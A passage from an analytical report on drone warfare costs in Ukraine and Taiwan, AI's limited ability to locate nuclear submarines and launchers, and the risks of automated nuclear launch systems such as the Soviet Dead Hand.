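The first two rows come from the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026) and *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (2026). The others come from UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. Nobody outside the war can fully check these figures, and those for November also count drones that Ukraine jammed.

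Small changes in these interception rates greatly change how many drones get through. Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones in May. If Ukraine stopped 95 per cent of them, about 375 got through. In October Russia launched fewer drones, 6,473, but about 1,600 got through, more than four times as many.

### Who wins on cost?

Estimates of the price of a propeller-driven Geran drone run from $35,000 in Military Times to $70,000 in Libertad Digital's *Ucrania desarrolla interceptores de 20.000 euros para contrarrestar los drones a reacción* (2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone expert, put it at $40,000 to $45,000 in UNIAN's *Украинские дроны вдвое дороже*. In its 2027 budget request, the US Army prices 2,798 Patriot missiles at $12.2 billion, or about $4.4 million each, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Seeks 2798 Patriot PAC-3 MSE Interceptors*. If a Geran costs $40,000, which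 is a reasonable working figure, a defender who fires one Patriot at it spends about 110 times as much as the attacker.

Interceptor drones reverse this. Delo.ua's *Реактивные "Шахеды" изменяют цену защиты* (2026) gives a price of about $2,500 for the Sting, a common Ukrainian model. Zelensky has claimed an average success rate of over 60 per cent for interceptors, which would put the cost of a kill at about $4,200. The army's own figures for February give a lower rate, with just over 1,500 kills from some 6,300 flights. Even if every flight used up a Sting, a kill would cost $10,500, about a quarter of the price of a Geran.

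A jet-powered Geran-5 costs about $100,000, according to Telegraf's *Российские дроны за $100 тысяч становятся проблемой для ПВО Украины*. Delo.ua's worked example assumes that stopping a jet drone takes two interceptors at $10,000 each. Detection and crews add $4,000, so the defender spends $24,000 per kill, far less than the attacker.

However, the defender also pays for the drones that it misses. For each drone launched, its expected cost is

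q × k + (1 − q) × V

where q is the share of drones stopped, k the cost of interceptors per kill, and V the damage done by a drone that gets through. If this comes to less than the price of the attacking drone, the attacker is losing money faster than the defender.

| Attacking drone | Interceptor cost per kill | Share stopped | Defender's cost if V = $200,000 | Defender's cost if V = $2 million |
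|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller, $40,000 | $4.4 million (Patriot) | 95% | $4.2 million | $4.3 million |
| Propeller, $40,000 | $10,500 | 95% | $20,000 | $110,000 |
| Propeller, $40,000 | $10,500 | 80% | $48,000 | $408,000 |
| Jet, $100,000 | $20,000 | 77% | $61,000 | $475,000 |
| Jet, $100,000 | $20,000 | 57% | $97,000 | $871,000 |

With cheap interceptors and a 95 per cent interception rate, the defender loses less money than the attacker unless the average hit does more than about $600,000 of damage. At 80 per cent, that threshold falls to about $158,000. Many targets are worth far more. A Ukrainian retailer estimated that it lost about 1 billion hryvnias (more than $20 million) of property when one distribution centre was destroyed.

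The table also leaves out deaths and the cost of taking shelter. Ukraine's economy minister says that each hour of air-raid alerts that stops business costs the country $45 million, the price of 450 Geran-5s. By this measure, a drone can cost Ukraine at least as much as its price even if it hits nothing.

It can still make sense to fire a Patriot at a cheap drone, because the missile may prevent damage that would cost far more than it does. For example, a $4.4 million shot might save a $50 million power station. But Ukraine has too few Patriots and needs them to stop ballistic missiles. It shot down only four of the 36 fired in an attack on 7 November, which Zelensky blamed on the shortage.

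### The front line and the deep rear

Drones have made it very dangerous to mass troops near the front. Ukraine is building a "Drone Line", a zone 15 kilometres deep in which its drones watch for anything that moves and attack it. Columns of vehicles are easy to see, and an attacker has to move while a defender can stay under cover. Cheap drones also let a small army cover a long front, which is when defenders gain in Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling model.

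Interceptors may weaken this advantage. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) reports that, by the General Staff's count, Ukraine shot down 7,225 of the 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones that Russia sent against targets near the front in the week to 4 November. This protected Ukrainian positions, but interceptors can also protect an advancing army. An army that could reliably stop nine in ten enemy drones might be able to mass its vehicles again. Better interceptors could therefore make it easier to take ground, though they also make cities safer.

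Drones also help attackers reach further. Hornet drones strike supply trucks more than 100 miles behind the front, and a defender whose fuel and ammunition don't arrive will eventually have to give ground. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War argues that Ukraine's innovations show the war is "not a stalemate".

Russia has used drones against cities mainly for coercion. The damage is severe, but Ukraine has not given in after nearly five years of war. So far, drones have been much better at stopping armies than at coercing a government.

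### The attack on the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked air bases deep inside Russia in an operation it called Spider's Web, which had taken more than 18 months to plan. The SBU smuggled small quadcopters into Russia, hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins and had the cabins loaded on to lorries. The drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying. When the lorries were near the bases, the roofs were opened by remote control and the drones flew out.

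The drones reached the Belaya base in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine, Olenya in the Arctic, and two bases closer to Moscow. An attack on a fifth base, in Russia's far east, failed. Zelensky said that 117 drones took part. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion of damage, but US officials told Reuters that about 20 had been hit and ten destroyed. Russia admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire. Even by the American estimate, drones that cost at most a few thousand dollars each had destroyed bombers that Russia no longer builds and cannot easily replace.

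AI seems to have played a supporting part. Pilots in Ukraine steered the drones by video over Russian mobile phone networks. According to the SBU, some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route to their targets. The SBU has not said how many, so outsiders cannot tell how much damage the drones would have done without AI. The operation depended far more on smuggling, surprise and bombers parked in the open. Its use of AI fits the state of the technology that month, when the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described new Russian drones that could home in on a target only after an operator had chosen it.

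The attack matters for strategic stability because the aircraft have both conventional and nuclear roles. Russia had been using its Tu-95 bombers to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, which gave Ukraine an ordinary military reason to destroy them. But they also carry nuclear missiles and form part of Russia's second-strike capability. In Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, one of the conditions for using nuclear weapons is an attack on critical military sites that would disrupt a nuclear response.

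Russia retaliated only with conventional missiles and drones. Losing the bombers hardly reduced its ability to answer a nuclear attack, since it still had its submarines and land-based missiles. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, could not have followed up with a disarming strike. The same raid would be far more dangerous in a crisis between two nuclear powers. A government that saw its bombers burning might take the raid for the start of a counterforce attack and would have little time to find out who had sent the lorries. Hardened shelters and better guards would reduce this danger fairly cheaply.

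### Could cheap drones deter an invasion of Taiwan?

Taiwan looks like a good place for deterrence by denial. China claims the island, and to invade it would have to send ships across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. China could not hide the ships, and troops are most exposed while landing. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US forces in the region, told The Washington Post of a plan to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to gain a month for other forces to arrive. Ukraine also offers some encouragement, since it drove Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea with missiles and explosive drone boats, despite having almost no navy.

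In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn gives general reasons to expect autonomous weapons to favour defenders. A defensive weapon can be cheaper because it may not have to move and can be designed for a battlefield that its owner knows. Machine vision is easy to confuse in unfamiliar conditions, and defenders have more control over the surroundings. But Kallenborn notes that swarms of drones could overwhelm air defences and clear the way for an attacker's aircraft. China's enormous manufacturing industry could build such swarms in very large numbers.

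The number of drones Taiwan would need depends on how many China could stop. Suppose that defeating a landing takes 1,000 hits, and that three-quarters of the drones that get past the fleet's defences hit a ship. Taiwan must then launch about 3,100 drones if China stops 57 per cent of them, and about 26,700 if China stops 95 per cent. At $100,000 each, the drones would cost $310 million in the first case and $2.7 billion in the second. Taiwan could afford either sum over several years, and Ukraine has used drones on this scale, launching more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. But a stock that would be ample at the lower interception rate would be far too small at the higher one, and in Ukraine rates have moved this far within months, when one side changed its engines or its interceptors.

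Taiwan would thus have to keep updating its drones and be able to keep making them during a war. This would be harder for Taiwan than for Ukraine, because Ukraine's allies can supply it by land, while China could blockade Taiwan. CSIS notes that China has already banned the sale of key drone components to Ukraine, and it would surely do the same to Taiwan. Small warheads would also have trouble sinking large ships, though they could wreck radars and landing craft.

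Drones could lower p, the attacker's chance of a successful invasion. They would deter China only if its leaders believed this beforehand. Ukraine's drones have helped to deny Russia a victory, but most of them did not exist in 2022, when Russia expected to win within days. Taiwan could demonstrate its drones in exercises, but this would help China design countermeasures. A large and frequently updated drone force would probably make an invasion less attractive, particularly to a leader who needs a quick success. It would do much less against a blockade, which China could enforce from further away.

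### Do drones make war easier to start?

Kallenborn also raises the opposite worry that a government may go to war more readily if it risks machines instead of soldiers. The earlier calculation for the attacker left out losses in the fighting. If L stands for those losses, an attack is worthwhile when p × G − r × C − L > S. Replacing soldiers with drones reduces L, which makes some attacks worthwhile that weren't before.

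This substitution has gone far in Ukraine. In April 2026 Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry or Ukrainian casualties. Robots carried out more than 22,000 missions at the front in the first three months of the year. Here, however, the robots were sparing the defender's soldiers. A defender with fewer losses can hold out for longer, which lowers p for the invader and may offset the fall in L.

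Fear of casualties may not hold every leader back, either. Russia invaded with a large army and has kept fighting despite enormous losses. This fear is probably a stronger restraint in democracies, where governments lose votes when soldiers die.

Drones also can't yet occupy a country. Capturing a trench is very different from governing a city, so an invader will still need many soldiers on the ground for some time. Raids and limited strikes are more tempting because they need few people and no occupation. Spider's Web, for example, put hardly any Ukrainian soldiers at risk, and its targets included part of a nuclear arsenal.

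## Finding hidden nuclear forces: can AI undermine retaliation?

Ukraine's drones could reach Russia's bombers because the aircraft were parked in the open at known bases. Submarines and mobile missile launchers are much harder to find, and to escape retaliation, an attacker would have to disable nearly all of them at almost the same time. AI could help with parts of this task, mostly by extracting more information from sensor data. It probably won't make a disarming strike safe any time soon, but governments may take dangerous precautions because they fear that it will.

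### How nuclear forces survive a first strike

Ballistic missile submarines survive by hiding. They can stay submerged for months, and seawater blocks radar and most other signals that give away ships and aircraft. The United States has fourteen, according to the Hoover Institution. The AI policy researcher Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that eight or nine are normally at sea. They spread out over tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russia and China mostly keep theirs in "bastions", areas near their own coasts where ships, aircraft and mines can threaten an intruder. Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* that they do this because their submarines are easier to detect and have to pass close to US allies to reach the open ocean.

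Russia and China also have mobile launchers, large lorries that carry missiles. In a crisis these can move between tunnels, bridges and camouflage netting, but in peacetime both countries keep them in garrisons whose positions are known.

Silos are easy to find, but only a very close hit can break their thick concrete. The Heritage Foundation's *America’s Strategic Deterrent* argues that an attacker must use up several powerful warheads on each one. If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo and the attacker fires two at each of 300 silos, an average of three silos survive. A government can also launch on warning, firing its missiles on evidence of an attack before any warhead has landed.

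### Why likely success is not enough

Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 12 submarines, and each outcome is independent of the others. The chance of destroying all 12 is 0.9 to the power of 12, or 28 per cent, so there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one survives. If the attacker's chance against each submarine rises to 99 per cent, there is still an 11 per cent chance that at least one survives.

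| Submarines at sea | Chance that at least one survives, if the attacker destroys each with probability 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 57% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 72% | 11% | 1.2% |

Sam Winter-Levy, a security researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so even a single survivor could retaliate heavily. In the earlier example of a nuclear war, an attack was worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation was below 0.9 per cent. To meet that standard against 12 submarines, the attacker would need a 99.92 per cent chance of destroying each one.

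The table assumes that the submarines survive or fail independently, which might not be true. A whole fleet may depend on the same few transmitters for its orders. Suppose an attacker leaves the submarines alone and has a 90 per cent chance of exploiting a flaw that cuts off all 12 at once. Each submarine still has a 90 per cent chance of being out of action, but the chance that at least one can respond falls from 72 per cent to 10 per cent because they all fail together.

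Pimpale considers every system for communicating with submarines vulnerable. But losing contact with submarines may only delay retaliation. For example, each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

The attacker's own mistakes can also affect every target at once. A tracking system might give a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each submarine if it works, but have a 10 per cent chance of having been fooled completely. The risk of retaliation would then be about 11 per cent, and better sensors alone couldn't bring it below 10 per cent. The attacker would find it very hard to rehearse against all the real submarines without alarming their owner. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who appeared on the podcast with Winter-Levy, doubts that a president would trust an AI system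 that claimed to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon.

Experts disagree about whether an attacker would need to be nearly certain of destroying the whole arsenal. Many scholars hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's arsenal would be pointless, because the rest could still devastate the United States. But US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing twenty cities is much worse than losing two. An imperfect AI-assisted strike is most likely to tempt a leader who already believes that nuclear war is coming.

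### Can AI find submarines?

Software can only analyse signals that reach a sensor. Underwater, the main signal is sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide because neither has heard the other. Stefanick writes that the range at which listening devices can detect submarines seems to be shrinking, even though signal processing has improved.

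Any detection program also has to trade missed submarines against false alarms. Suppose a navy divides 30 million square kilometres of ocean into 300,000 squares and wrongly reports a submarine in 0.1 per cent of them. If it finds all 12 real submarines, it will also have 300 false contacts. AI that cut the false-alarm rate to a tenth would reduce these to 30, but the navy would still have to check or attack 42 places within minutes.

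In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. The only real gain was an incremental one, from using AI to process the sound that passive sonar picks up. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades, and Stefanick expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

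Others expect submarines to become easier to find. An article from City St George's, a London university, points to networks of drone vessels and to satellite radar that can detect the faint ripples a submarine causes at the surface. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a Chinese network in the western Pacific with five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space. AI is well suited to combining such data, because several weak signals from the same place can together be strong evidence of a submarine. But the sensors have to be in the right places, and many would sit in waters where an opponent could jam or sabotage them.

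The search for antineutrinos shows a physical limit that AI can do little about. A submarine's reactor constantly emits these particles, and they pass straight through seawater, so making the submarine quieter does not hide them. Pimpale calls neutrino detection a wildcard that might remove the need to watch the whole ocean from space. However, nearly all the particles also pass through detectors without being caught, and AI cannot analyse the ones that are missed. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, calculates that a 20,000-tonne detector in the Strait of Gibraltar would detect a submarine taking the least favourable route about half the time. In the wide gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, about 80 detectors would do worse than that.

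The United States did track many Soviet submarines during the Cold War. The submarines were noisy, and in the 1960s and 1970s they had to pass through that same gap, over microphones the US Navy had laid on the seabed, to get within range of their targets. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled that in the mid-1980s "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Cote (2019) concludes that whether submarines can stay hidden depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where.

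AI is therefore a greater danger to Chinese and Russian submarines than to American ones. But sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than off a rival's coast. Stefanick expects new technology to help Russia and China guard their bastions before it helps the United States search them.

### Mobile launchers and silos

AI is better suited to finding launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China displays its launchers in parades, providing plenty of pictures for training software. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warned that such technology was already making it easier to attack other countries' nuclear forces.

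An attacker also has to hit the launcher before it drives away. In unclassified studies, the attacker usually does this by bombarding the whole area where the launcher might be. Suppose a launcher can drive at 50 kilometres an hour in any direction and a warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres.

| Time to analyse the image | Missile's flight time | Area where the launcher could be | Warheads needed |
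|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 7,900 km² | about 280 |
| None | 30 minutes | 2,000 km² | about 70 |
| None | 10 minutes | 220 km² | about 8 |

Instant analysis would cut the number of warheads needed by three-quarters. The rest of the delay is physical, and only closer or faster missiles can reduce it. If the launchers drove twice as fast, the number of warheads in the second row would go back up to 280. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, which makes the search easier. But they can also hide in tunnels, and nine convincing decoys for each launcher would multiply the number of targets by ten.

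Defenders don't need advanced AI for any of this. Lalwani mentions putting netting over roads, and shooting down satellites in a crisis to open gaps in an opponent's view. The attacker can improve its software in response, but it would have to be sure it had seen through every trick.

A surprise attack in peacetime would avoid most of the search, because the launchers would be in their garrisons, many submarines would be in port, and only a few would be at sea. Pimpale regards this as the most feasible kind of disarming strike, but it would still be enormous. Pimpale cites a 2006 estimate by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that destroying Russia's fixed nuclear targets would take 2,890 warheads. Preparing such an attack would take months, and a leak could lead Russia to disperse its launchers and submarines.

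To destroy missiles in their silos, an attacker must hit them before the defender launches them. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, which may be long enough for the defender to launch on warning. A submarine near the coast could hit inland targets in about ten minutes by firing missiles on a low, flat path. This technology already exists and hardly depends on AI.

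### Missile defence

An attacker could tolerate a few surviving missiles if it could shoot them down. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success, according to Pimpale. If it fires four at each warhead and they fail independently, it has a 96 per cent chance of stopping any given warhead. At that rate it could engage only 11 warheads, with a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all, and one surviving submarine could launch far more than 11.

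AI could help missile defences predict a warhead's path and distinguish warheads from decoys. Telling them apart depends partly on data, much of which the opponent controls. The opponent can hide its decoys, or behave misleadingly in missile tests that it knows others are watching. Missile defence is also physically limited by the number of interceptors within reach. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so most would be out of reach when a missile was launched.

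Costs have also favoured the side firing the missiles. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the example of a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to stop. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, firing four at each missile would cost $400,000, less than the missile itself. But if each missile also released ten decoys that the software could not recognise, stopping everything would take 44 interceptors and cost $4.4 million. Cheaper interceptors may therefore achieve little unless AI can also tell decoys from missiles.

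Golden Dome, a missile shield that President Trump announced in May 2025, is meant to include interceptors in space. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Getting into orbit has become much cheaper without AI. In 1981, $1 million lifted about 15 kilograms into low orbit, and by 2018 it lifted 667 kilograms (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, 2025).

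Rivals can also build weapons that avoid defences. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, which could fly extremely long routes around them. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) notes that experts do not expect Russia's ability to retaliate to collapse soon, even without the missile. The study adds that Russia might launch the missile early in a crisis to keep it safe, and that an opponent could mistake the launch for preparation for an attack.

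### Disruption before launch

"Left of launch" operations, which aim to stop missiles before they are fired, could also prevent retaliation. US Army and Navy chiefs called for such methods in a 2014 memo, and the methods now include cyberattacks and sabotage as well as strikes on launch sites, according to The New Republic. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists has argued that adding physical strikes turns missile defence into a first-strike capability, and that Russia and China will not accept the American claim that it is defensive.

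AI could make the most direct difference by helping attackers hack nuclear command and control, because finding flaws in software is almost entirely a data problem. Command and control uses a lot of old software, which almost certainly has flaws. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the weapons themselves are simple and not connected to any network, but they accept that hackers might reach the systems that carry launch orders.

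Those systems are hard to disable all at once. The US network has more than 150 component systems, and some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, beneath rock that AI can't make easier to penetrate. An attacker would also have to test its malware on a model of a secret network it only partly understands. If the defender found the malware first, it might conclude that an attack was about to begin.

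Delaying retaliation may be a more realistic aim. Pimpale guesses that killing a country's leaders would delay it by about ten minutes. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says the delay could last from minutes to hours. Either could be long enough for warheads to reach the silos, though submarines could wait and retaliate later.

The people who run nuclear forces are targets too. Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, some of whom worried that phone data and social media could reveal who these people are. An attacker could then use AI to send each of them tailored threats or false messages, perhaps thousands at once.

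### Could a large AI lead change this?

Pimpale argues that expense, more than physics, has prevented disarming strikes. An attacker has to defeat launch on warning, destroy the submarines, launchers and silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford to work on all of these at once, with fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

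Its rival could build more silos, but each might cost more than the weapons needed to destroy it. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this might reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo. The leader might never need to attack, because the threat of a strike would give it enormous power to coerce.

The tenfold saving looks optimistic. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly, two rocket companies that spend between half and two-thirds of their money on research and administration. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on making and launching the rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold saving would also require cutting production costs by at least two-thirds. Pimpale replies that some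 of those costs are hidden engineering work, and gives the example of a $100,000 navigation device with only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But in a longer essay, Pimpale concedes that manufacturing satellites and other sensors in large numbers is the biggest uncertainty, because much of the know-how is unwritten.

The lead also has to last. Pimpale estimates that turning a sufficient lead into the ability to disarm a rival would take two to five years, and puts the current US lead over China at seven months. If the lead stayed that small, China would have equally good design tools for most of that time. The lead could grow if AI speeds up its own development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a country could easily get far enough ahead, because rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

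Opponents would probably notice huge constellations of satellites and interceptors going up, and could use the time to develop decoys, quieter submarines or new ways of delivering weapons. Pimpale answers that the leading country could counter these measures faster than its rival could invent them, and might disguise its sensors as ordinary communications satellites. This reply is the weakest part of the argument about finding submarines and launchers, because a rival could make many cheap, simple countermeasures without better AI. The reply is stronger for missile defence if AI can solve the decoy problem.

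A sudden advance in software is more worrying. If AI made much better use of signals that a country already collected, its rivals might not know. Winter-Levy thinks this could open a "window of vulnerability" until they adapted. But the attacker would be risking its own cities on an untested system, so its rivals might adapt before it dared to strike.

Goldstein and Salib warn against underrating AI, but also against assuming that it can do anything. They are unsure whether nuclear deterrence would survive artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Physics still limits how much usable sound gets through churning seawater, no matter how well AI analyses it. On present evidence, their uncertainty seems more justified than Pimpale's confidence. But governments may act on the argument that AI could provide a disarming capability even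 if that argument is wrong.

### When fear is enough

A state that doubts its second-strike capability can build more weapons. Pimpale cites Pentagon estimates that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and about 600 in 2025, and may have 1,000 by 2030. Fear of AI-assisted tracking could add to this buildup, though AI is unlikely to be the main reason for it. The United States might respond to a larger Chinese arsenal by expanding its own.

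Launch on warning costs less but leaves leaders only minutes to decide. In about 1980, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a phone call warning that hundreds of missiles were on their way. A minute before he planned to ring Carter, he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm. If a policy of launching quickly carried a 0.2 per cent risk of accidental war each year, the risk over 30 years would be about 6 per cent. The policy makes the country safer only if it reduces the risk of deliberate attack by more than it raises the risk of accidental war. A government frightened by exaggerated claims about a rival's AI could easily get this comparison wrong.

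A state might also let more officers order a launch, so that killing its leaders would not prevent retaliation. Goldstein and Salib expect some states to consider this, or even automatic retaliation, if AI seemed about to neutralise their arsenals. Either policy would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Even modest precautions carry risks, because launchers that drive faster have more accidents and submarines that communicate less are harder to call back.

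These steps can add to the fear that caused them. If China moves its launchers out of their garrisons because it fears a surprise attack, the United States may think China is preparing to attack. John Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has described using AI to track other states' nuclear forces continuously as especially destabilising. A country that did without such tracking would lose some ability to limit damage in a war, but its rivals would have less reason to keep their missiles ready to launch at short notice.

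### Could AI make warning more reliable?

AI may also reduce the risk of a mistaken launch. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI would be hugely beneficial for early warning, but that the decision to launch must stay with the president. The experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed also saw better warning as one of AI's main benefits. A leader who is more confident in the warning system, and in the survival of the country's forces, can wait longer before deciding whether to launch. Rhombus, a company that sells AI predictions to the US military, claims its software helped to calm tensions between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not a nuclear escalation. The New Republic reports that about 25,000 (78 per cent) of the 32,000 predictions one Rhombus product made in 2023 were correct, which is far too low a rate to justify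 a nuclear decision.

The benefit also depends on keeping sources of warning separate. Suppose satellites and ground radars each wrongly report a mass attack on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day once in a million days on average, or about every 2,700 years. If one AI system interprets the data from both, a single mistake by that system could produce both false warnings, so they could coincide far more often. An opponent who learned how to fool the system could also make it report a false attack or miss a real one.

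## Automated nuclear launch and the promise of human control

A nuclear power can hide its missiles well and still fail to retaliate if an attack kills everyone with the authority to launch them. One way around this is to automate part of the launch order. The Soviet Union did so in the 1980s, and two American writers have urged the United States to do the same. At least four nuclear powers have instead made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but it is far from clear what that commitment requires.

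### The Soviet Dead Hand

Soviet planners feared that American missiles could reach Moscow within minutes and kill the country's leaders before they gave any order. Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, entered service in the mid-1980s as a safeguard against this. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, a network of sensors monitored for the radiation, tremors and changes in air pressure that a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory would cause. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. If it had none, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. The officer could then send up command rockets, which would radio launch orders to missiles across the country. Some version of Perimeter may still be active.

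Perimeter was therefore only partly automatic. It could change who had the authority to order a launch, but a person still had to give the order.

If an attacker has a 99.5 per cent chance of killing the leaders and cutting their communications in time, the chance of retaliation is 0.5 per cent. That is below the 0.9 per cent limit in the earlier example, so the attack is worthwhile. A backup that works only half the time would raise the chance of retaliation to about 50 per cent, so even a fairly unreliable system should deter the attack.

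Perimeter could deter an attack only if the attacker knew about it, but the Soviet Union kept it secret from American leaders. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system, later said that it had a different benefit. Leaders who are sure that their side will retaliate even if they are killed have less reason to launch at the first warning, so they can wait to see whether it is real. If he was right, Perimeter helped crisis stability even though it did not deter the United States.

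### Does the United States need one?

In a 2019 essay, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin propose an AI-based American system that would detect an attack and direct the retaliation according to decisions made in advance. They worry that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could leave a president very little time to respond. An attack might cripple nuclear command and control before any order went out, or the president might make a rash decision.

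Two false alarms show the main danger. On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland indicated a massive Soviet missile attack. The radar had picked up echoes from the Moon rising over Norway, which its designers had not allowed for. Officers at the air-defence headquarters in Colorado doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

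On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged this a computer error and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with five missiles. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, use the incident to illustrate the danger of relying on immature or poorly tested systems.

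In both cases, people used knowledge that was not in the sensor data. This matters because the chance that an alarm is genuine depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a warning system detects 99.9 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm once in ten years. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm that day has about a 0.4 per cent chance of being genuine. If the alarm comes during a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that day is 1 per cent, it has about a 97 per cent chance of being genuine. The sensor readings could be identical on both days. An automated system would therefore need a good estimate of how likely war is, and there have been very few nuclear crises from which to learn one.

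The false alarms of 1960 and 1983 would not have set off Perimeter, which waited for actual explosions. An American system could wait too, but then it and its links to the missiles would have to survive the first explosions. If it had to fire before an attack destroyed the command network, it would have to act on warnings, and a similar false alarm could start a war. The United States also needs such a system less than a country whose whole arsenal is easy to destroy, because American submarines at sea would probably survive an attack. A more reliable way to send orders to those submarines would address much of Lowther and McGiffin's concern at far less risk.

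Schwartz and Horowitz also warn that hackers might trigger an automated system, or disable it just before an attack. They add that machine learning is harder to understand than the fixed rules of Dead Hand, and that fast systems leave little time to correct mistakes. The US stock market recovered from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars in minutes, but nobody could undo a nuclear strike.

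People make mistakes too, and a less sceptical officer might have reported the 1983 warning as real. But people tend to make different mistakes from machines, so they are useful as a second check.

### Automation as a threat

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that Perimeter was a defensive system. They are more worried that a government could use automation for coercion. For example, it might invade a neighbour and threaten nuclear war against anyone who came to help.

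Such threats are usually hard to believe. If the target has a second-strike capability, carrying out the threat would be close to suicide. There is also a strong taboo against using nuclear weapons, even against countries that have none.

Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of nuclear strategy, compared this kind of confrontation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window should win, because the other driver knows that only they can still swerve. Governments can do something similar by putting missiles on high alert or by letting junior officers launch them, but someone must still choose to fire. A computer will fire even when that is suicidal, unless it is programmed not to. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore expected an automated threat to be more credible than the same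 threat from a leader who could still back out.

### The Estonia experiment

They tested this on members of the British public and members of parliament (MPs). Participants read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia, which Britain has promised to help defend because it belongs to NATO. Vladimir Putin is still in power, and the war in Ukraine ended in 2025. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

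In one version, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO launching a missile or deploying strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

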